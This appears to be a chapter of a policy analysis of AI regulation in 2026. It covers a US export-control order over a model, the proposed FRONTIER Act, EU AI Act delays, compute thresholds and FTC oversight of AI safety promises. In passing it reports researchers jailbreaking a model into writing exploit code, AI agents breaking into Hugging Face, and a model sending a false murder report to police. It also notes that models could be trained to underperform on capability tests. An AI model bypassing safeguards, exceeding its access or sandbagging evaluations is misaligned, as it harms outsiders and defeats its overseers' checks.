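Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred every foreign national from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for everyone.

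The government's order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, although it did not require the company to cut off American citizens. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. These letters had usually covered chip sales to particular customers, not every foreigner in the world. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), so the basic facts don't depend on Anthropic's word alone.

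The controls lasted 18 days:

- On 26 June, the government allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it.
- On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 became available worldwide again.

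The public therefore got stable access to Fable 5 about three weeks later than Anthropic had planned. The order may also have slowed Anthropic's research, because for two weeks the company's foreign employees couldn't use its best models. Very few AI rules affect a lab's internal work that much.

### Was the danger real?

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

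When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all the models tested could write the attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it reported that government researchers had also tested its safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

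Anthropic restored access with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The order produced a specific improvement within weeks, but it made things worse for ordinary users and for the defenders who lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product over a minor weakness, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model. It still supported a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process was transparent and based on technical evidence.

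The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. The government also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Since 2009, the Commerce Department's published opinions had held that using software online was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control such use. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

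The government's influence extended to OpenAI, which it asked to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Less than a month earlier, the president's order had ruled out any requirement for approval. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may find it hard to treat the government's next request as voluntary.

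### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, would give the government a clearer power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. It would apply above the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ calculations, which a new official in the Commerce Department could raise but not lower.

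The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers and adds duties at each:

- Every developer above the threshold would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. To count as large, it must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
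- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years, would also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records and assessments.

The spending test makes the second tier broader than California's in one respect, since it would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers. The incident rules are also broader, because any loss of control over a frontier model would count, whether or not it hurt anyone. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face under these rules.

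An audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, while a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe. Even with all the evidence, people can reasonably disagree about that. The bill defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Like OpenAI's framework, it leaves out harms such as a slow fall in hiring.

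Each violation of these rules could cost a company up to $1 million for every day it continued. A company that only just qualified as very large would have about $4.6 million in daily revenue, so a single ongoing violation could cost it more than a fifth of that. For a company with ten times the revenue, the share would be about 2%.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could cover release, internal use or even further development, so it could slow research, which the European and Chinese rules mostly don't restrict.

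The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding, and in an emergency could do so without warning the company. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding based on evidence and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding each time. A company that ignored an order could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

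A single provisional order under the bill could have covered the whole Fable 5 episode. Courts generally could not review such an order until a final order was issued, though a company could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department. So in one respect the government could act more freely than it did in June. But it would have to show a present or impending risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and a jailbreak that revealed flaws other models could also find would be unlikely to qualify.

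The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another order like the one in June, because the government could cite the need to protect secrets from foreign intelligence services rather than a catastrophic risk.

Most of the bill's other effects would come slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and large developers would have at least a year from the bill's passage to publish their frameworks.

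### Should federal law replace state laws?

The most disputed part of the bill has been *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state rules and definitions burden companies, especially small ones (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025.

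That argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for laws on frontier models. Small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ calculations, and the companies that do can afford legal advice in three states. The California and New York laws are also similar enough that a company can meet most of the requirements of both with one framework.

Opponents worry that Congress will remove state protections and then fail to keep its own rules up to date. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, almost equally split between the parties, asked Congress to remove that clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) called the draft the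 best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption of state laws made it worse than no law.

The bill introduced in July covers fewer subjects than the earlier version but drops the three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause was aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

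The bill text does not delay preemption, so it could displace those state laws as soon as it passed, up to a year before the federal framework duties took effect. This could temporarily weaken the oversight that the bill is meant to strengthen.

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would replace this clause with *floor preemption*. States could keep or pass more protective laws, and the federal law would displace only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models with little human involvement.

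A floor would remove the risk of losing stronger state laws, but it would give the industry much less of what it wants. Courts or officials would still have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, if one law required a short report within 24 hours and another required a thorough report within 15 days, the first would warn people sooner, but the second might provide more information about how to respond.

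### What could the new Congress pass?

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many proposals, including several that go much further than the FRONTIER Act:

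- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from its risks.
- The Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce, would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards were in place.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

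The two bans would do more to slow development than any AI law now in force, but they are the least likely to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, an override would need the votes of 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

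Given his record, Trump would probably veto anything resembling a ban. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February, his administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state senate.

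The FRONTIER Act is harder to predict. It might appeal to the White House because its emergency orders would give a firmer legal basis to a power the administration has already claimed. But the administration has also sought a single, light national standard, and floor preemption would give up most of that. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan might go ahead without him. A bill with only Democratic sponsors would start out far from having the support of 11 Republican senators.

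Supporters could attach a smaller measure to a bill that the president needs. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. This wouldn't guarantee success, but when Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, large majorities in both chambers overrode him.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. State governments may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and the Utah bill's author plans to bring it back next year. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws will remain in force, and companies will have no reason under federal law to weaken the frameworks that California requires them to publish.

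## Can law keep pace with AI, and what does it cost?

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act next year, large developers would have at least another year to publish the frameworks it requires. Critics of binding rules think law will always be this slow. They also argue that AI laws go out of date, cost more than they are worth, protect large companies from competition and drive development abroad.

### Too early or too late

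David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course early on, but doesn't yet know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are one of his examples. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. The harm from crashes and exhaust fumes is now well known, but whole cities depend on cars.

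The lack of early knowledge, at least, affects voluntary guardrails too. OpenAI knew far more about its agents than any legislator did, but still didn't adequately monitor the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. A developer can widen access to a restricted model later, but can't take back weights it has published.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term *pacing problem* for the growing gap between technology and law. He attributes the gap to two causes: laws tend to be written as if technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. Both problems have affected the EU's AI Act.

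### Seven years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-3 the year before. The EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

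Most of the original proposal concerned *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. Suppliers will have to test and document these systems and make sure a person can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for those built into products. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

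The table compares this timeline with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can manage. It assumes that the horizon doubles every 196 days, METR's average since 2019, so it grows by a factor of 2^(d/196) in *d* days. The last two rows also assume that this trend continues.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Years since the proposal | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3.3 | about 70-fold |
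| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 4.3 | about 250-fold |
| Original start for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 5.3 | about 900-fold |
| New start for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6.6 | about 5,000-fold |
| New start for high-risk products | August 2028 | 7.3 | about 12,000-fold |

Recent growth has been faster than this average. The measured horizon rose about 200-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while doubling every 196 days would have produced a rise of about 40-fold.

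Still, the high-risk duties are less outdated than the comparison makes them look, because they depend on what people use a system for, not on how capable it is. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, a better model doesn't weaken the case for requiring that a person be able to overrule it. Rapid progress is a bigger problem for the rules on general-purpose models, which have to anticipate what those models will be able to do.

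The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, not to progress in AI. The EU had set a deadline before anyone had worked out in detail how companies could comply. The Commission had suggested starting the duties once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. That would have spared companies from having to comply without standards, but it would also have let slow standard-writers delay the law.

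The EU's amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the first deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited saved it. Companies may therefore be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

The same amendment shows that the EU can also act quickly. It passed less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the original Act took more than three years. The amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, because such systems had become widespread since the Act was adopted. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and any system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards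 are judged by the current state of the art, so the law will not need rewriting whenever image generators improve.

The amendment may make adaptation harder because it weakened one of the few AI rules that directly helped workers adjust. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now only have to support their staff in learning about it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, nevertheless says that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The EU weakened the rule partly to reduce the burden on small companies.

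### Why computing thresholds age

Laws on frontier AI usually select models by how much computing their training used, but a given ability takes less computing as training becomes more efficient. At the rate implied by Mosaic's claim about GPT-3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today, California's threshold, would take only 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in two years. After that, a new model with the same ability could fall below both. (Mosaic's figure is for cost, so it may include cheaper chips as well as better training methods.)

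Developers can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. California's law counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards a model's computing total, but that adds little if the original model was well below the threshold.

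A model can also become more capable without extra training if it uses more computing when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training calculations in a model that answers immediately, but might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to check, as it is when an attack either works or fails. None of the three sets of rules Ansari examined, from the EU, the United States and Britain, counts the computing a model uses to answer.

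### How regulators can keep thresholds useful

A fixed threshold still identifies the leading developers, because the biggest spender usually reaches a new ability first. It would cover the company that first built a model with a dangerous new skill, but could miss companies that copied the skill cheaply a few years later. That gap is acceptable in a law meant to give officials early notice, but not in one meant to stop the skill from spreading. Ansari also considers thresholds useful as a first screen but insufficient on their own.

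Regulators can also change the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Officials can update a fixed value, which is the approach the EU and the United States chose, or the law can include a formula that changes the value automatically. A formula would avoid delays, but legislators would have to predict how fast training will become more efficient. It can also be unclear whether to raise or lower the threshold, because more efficient training is a reason to lower it and better defences are a reason to raise it.

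The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from suddenly having to comply, but it also prevents the official from adjusting the threshold when a dangerous ability requires less compute. At Mosaic's rate, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ in four years to keep covering the same ability. It would then cover many more developers, most of whose models would probably be harmless.

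Legislators can avoid this by tying duties to a model's measured abilities. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it. Trump's June order similarly selects models by testing how well they can hack. But someone has to pay for the tests, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. A law could use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models to test first, and the test results to decide which safeguards each one needs.

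Regulators could also monitor how people use models. For instance, cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Ansari assessed 20 methods of monitoring or controlling the use of AI and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a powerful state running a model itself, and anyone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards. The assessments are mostly one person's judgment, though a second assessor checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

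### What did Europe's data-protection law cost?

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term cost, so economists look at older digital rules, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

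The number of apps leaving the store each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 around the time GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, 1.1 million more apps left than usual, and the number available fell by about a third. Few people used the apps that disappeared, which together had only about 3% of the market. The 47.2% fall in new apps probably mattered more, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

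To estimate the harm to users, Janßen and colleagues built a model of demand for apps and removed 47.2% of the apps at random. In the long run, this reduced *consumer surplus*, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. The loss was only 17.5% if developers could partly predict which apps would succeed, since weaker apps would then be more likely to disappear. If users could switch between apps much more easily than the economists estimated, the loss was about 13%.

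The study had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. The figure for developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. This could mean that GDPR affected developers worldwide, as the economists think, or that something else caused the exits.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that Google was cleaning up its store. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it had begun removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store did not drop comparably in 2018.

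The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a clean-up by Google doesn't explain. The two analyses suggest that GDPR probably discouraged people from launching apps, but they give weaker support to the claim that it removed a third of existing ones. Apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely to disappear as those that didn't, but Google's privacy rules could also explain that.

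The estimated 32% loss also excludes the value of privacy. Janßen and colleagues separately estimated the loss at $28.74 per user a year and the privacy benefit at $1.13 to $11.25, but they had little confidence in their dollar estimate of the loss. For the benefit, they counted only a small fall in apps' requests for sensitive information and left out other benefits, such as the right to have personal data deleted. They declined to judge GDPR on these results alone.

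Studies of AI laws will face the same difficulty, because researchers can count apps that disappear much more easily than cyberattacks that a law prevented. GDPR also applied to developers of every size, while the main frontier laws cover only a few large companies. GDPR is therefore a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which will also apply to small companies that sell recruitment software.

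### The $600 billion estimate

American opponents of state AI laws cite a much larger cost. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that replacing those laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. CCIA is the trade association that Matt Schruers leads. According to CFO Dive, it lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

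Cheaper government contracts would account for $39 billion of the total. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and, without offering evidence, that preemption would increase AI use by 20%. Multiplying these gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

The other $561 billion would come from higher tax revenue, and this part of the calculation has a more serious flaw. CCIA starts with a forecast from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. It then counts 17.3% of each year's gain as tax revenue and attributes all of it to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained, because the forecast is for the effect of AI rather than the effect of removing those laws.

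CCIA's own assumption about adoption gives a much smaller number. If preemption increased the use of AI by 20%, and the economic gain rose in proportion, preemption would account for a sixth of the gain. The extra tax would then be about $94 billion, and even that depends on the 20% figure, which is unsupported.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, had put the total saving at up to $269 billion. His later estimate is more than double that because he used different economic forecasts, not because he had new evidence about state laws. Neither estimate measures how much any state law has slowed adoption or subtracts the value of the harm such laws prevent.

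Conflicting state rules can still be expensive. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, another business lobby, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about rising legal costs from such rules. The figure doesn't measure spending, but a small lender working in several states could face real costs if each had its own rules for automated decisions. This is a reason to align the rules on how businesses use AI, but a much weaker argument against frontier laws, which don't apply to small lenders.

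### Do large developers want rules that exclude their rivals?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called *regulatory capture*. Large companies can gain even from rules that cost them money. If audits and legal advice cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue could not afford them. Andrew Ferguson expressed the same worry when he warned about "moat digging".

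Limiting a law to the largest companies removes most of this advantage. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing for them. The New York State Senate's opinion piece *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that compliance costs are trivial for the biggest technology companies. But a revenue limit gives a growing company a reason to stay just below it. To soften this effect, the European Union's 2026 amendment extended some of the AI Act's concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones.

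Size limits don't help when a rule excludes a particular way of distributing AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. OpenAI can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but an open-weight developer can't shut down copies that people have downloaded. If the law covered open-weight models, even a large and careful developer would have to stop publishing its weights, and companies with closed models would gain. The restriction might be justified if open models were dangerous enough, but legislators would need to argue for it openly rather than leave it implicit in a technical requirement.

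Companies can also use their influence to weaken regulation, as Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to do with rules on outside audits. A weak law may protect the largest companies better than a strict one, since it lets them say the government already regulates them. It also gives everyone else less time to adapt.

### Would development move abroad?

The AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To avoid the law, a company would have to give up its European customers, not just move its offices.

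Some companies have responded to regulation by withholding individual products from a market. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not offer EU users a model that could handle both images and text, because it considered the EU's rules too unpredictable. Europeans went without the model, but Meta could keep developing it. A rule about sales can therefore protect or deprive people in one region without much effect on how fast AI improves elsewhere.

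A limit on training is easier to avoid by moving, because a company could train a model in one country and sell it in another. Moving would take time, since the company would need chips, electricity and skilled staff there. A government could also apply the limit to models trained abroad but sold at home. It would still have little power over foreign competitors that didn't need its market, so a strict limit on training depends on other governments adopting one too.

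The New York opinion piece argues that China has caught up with the United States in AI despite having more national AI rules. That overstates China's progress, since British and American testers found in July that Kimi K3 was still significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. China's rules also exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. Its experience suggests that a country can regulate public AI services without stopping development, but offers little evidence of what would happen if a country restricted training.

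### Which objections apply to any law?

Many of these objections concern poorly designed laws. Legislators can write thresholds that officials may lower as well as raise, prepare standards before setting deadlines, and exempt small companies. They can also publish the reasons for a rule, so that outsiders can judge whether it protects the public or the companies that asked for it.

*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, recommends light-touch regulation, partly because stricter rules would probably face a presidential veto. But a law can be light either because it demands little or because it applies to few companies. Strict duties for five frontier developers could cost the economy less than a simple form that every business using AI had to complete, and they would do more to delay a dangerous release.

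Even with better drafting, legislators will always have to act before they fully understand a new technology, and one country can't control what everyone else builds. Law will also change more slowly than company policy. That can be an advantage, because a company can't repeal an inconvenient law the way Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause, by updating its own policy.

Slow lawmaking matters most for cyberattacks, because open-weight models can match a new hacking ability within months. Even the EU's quick amendment took longer than the highest estimate of that lag, so a law written after such an ability appears will usually be too late to delay its spread. To be in time, the law has to give officials the power to respond before anyone knows exactly what the threat will be, and limit how long they can use that power without new evidence.

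## Can law enforce what companies promise?

A company can rewrite its safety rules in days, while a legislature may need years to change the law. *Co-regulation* is meant to combine the speed of private rules with the force of law. Companies or private experts write the detailed standards, and a public authority enforces them. American advertising works partly this way. A company that thinks a rival's advertisement is misleading can complain to the National Advertising Division, a private body. The division can't punish an advertiser that ignores its decisions, but it can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has the power to punish.

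BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues for a similar system for AI. The nonprofit runs the advertising division, so it has an interest in the idea. When a company voluntarily shows officials a new model, as under President Trump's June order, the officials learn something about the model, but nobody has to judge it against a standard. For frontier AI, enforcement could come from consumer law, a code attached to a statute, publicly approved inspectors, or lawsuits.

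### When is a broken promise deception?

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even where no other law required them to have a policy. A safety promise could become enforceable in the same way. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce the commitments in the White House accord.

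Suppose a company that signed the accord tells its customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, but it has never hired one. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, which National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* summarises, the agency would have to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something misleading.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
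3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Misleading a significant minority of consumers can be enough.

Most breaches of safety promises would be harder to prove. The accord calls for "robust" controls, and a company could call almost any control robust. The signatories also made their promises to the president, so the FTC would probably need advertisements or product pages that repeated them to customers. A bank choosing a coding agent may well care whether the agent stays within its limits, but a student using a chatbot to revise for an exam may not.

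Deception law also fits badly when the victim is an outsider, such as Hugging Face, whose break-in did not result from relying on OpenAI's advertising. In such cases the FTC would have to use Section 5's ban on unfair practices and prove a substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act unless another statute or rule applies. It first obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it in 2019. According to Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does*, the FTC can also use an order to change a company's operations, require continuing monitoring, and restrict what individual executives do. An order against an AI company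 could therefore replace a vague term like "robust" with specific duties.

However, deception law can't stop a company from weakening its promise, because it only requires the company's conduct to match its statements. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge to pause, which also removed the basis for any later claim that it had broken the pledge. If the FTC enforced safety promises strictly, companies might make fewer and vaguer ones.

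### What has the FTC's inquiry produced?

By early November 2026, the FTC had demanded documents and testimony from AI companies but had brought no case. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency had begun its investigation earlier in the year. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord.

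On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs a public claim to compare with the company's conduct. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

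Other incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face also prompted the inquiry. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The July incidents could not have broken the White House accord, which did not yet exist. The FTC could still compare the companies' conduct with older promises, such as their published safety frameworks.

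Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, rejects the idea that a company can blame its agents. He said in September that reviews of the agents' logs showed that they had followed instructions, not acted on their own. If he is right, a company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Companies selling shares have to disclose many risks that never materialise, so the disclosure shows only that Anthropic considers these outcomes possible.

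The FTC also depends heavily on the White House. It normally has five commissioners, but at the start of December it had only two, both Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. In his AI plan that year, he told the agency to reconsider any order that placed an undue burden on AI innovation, as Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

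The policy behind the Rytr decision would not protect a company that lied about safety. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the FTC has become less willing to punish companies for what their AI could be used to do but still pursues false claims about AI products. It is less certain that the FTC would bring such a case over an accord that the president himself arranged. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

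State governments can act without the FTC. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

The inquiry also covers METR, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to examine their incidents. The FTC has not accused METR of breaking the law. But if investigating an accident can lead to a government inquiry into the outside evaluator, some evaluators may be less willing to take on such work, or may write less down.

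### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act partly solves the problem of weakened promises by making safety a legal duty, whatever a company has promised. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that spells out how developers can meet the Act's broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants.

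The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines which risks it will accept and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, the developer assesses four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It reports the results to the AI Office. By including manipulation, the code covers a risk that OpenAI chose to drop from its own framework in 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion.

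The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. For example, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

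The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, but signing changes how they prove that they comply. A company that signs can point to the code. The Commission then mainly checks whether the company follows it, and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta, which did not sign, has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more requests for information. The same is true of xAI for transparency and copyright.

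A signatory can still weaken its safety framework, but it has to send the new version to the AI Office with an explanation. A company that follows its new framework exactly may be breaking the Act if the framework no longer reduces systemic risk enough. The Act also makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful, whereas OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax some safeguards in that situation.

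The main weakness is that each developer proposes its own limits for acceptable risk. Officials then have to judge whether a limit on, say, hacking ability is too high, which takes people who understand both the models and the attacks. If the AI Office lacks such people, it will tend to accept what the companies propose. The code calls for independent evaluators, who could help, but allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified one.

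### Private inspectors with public approval

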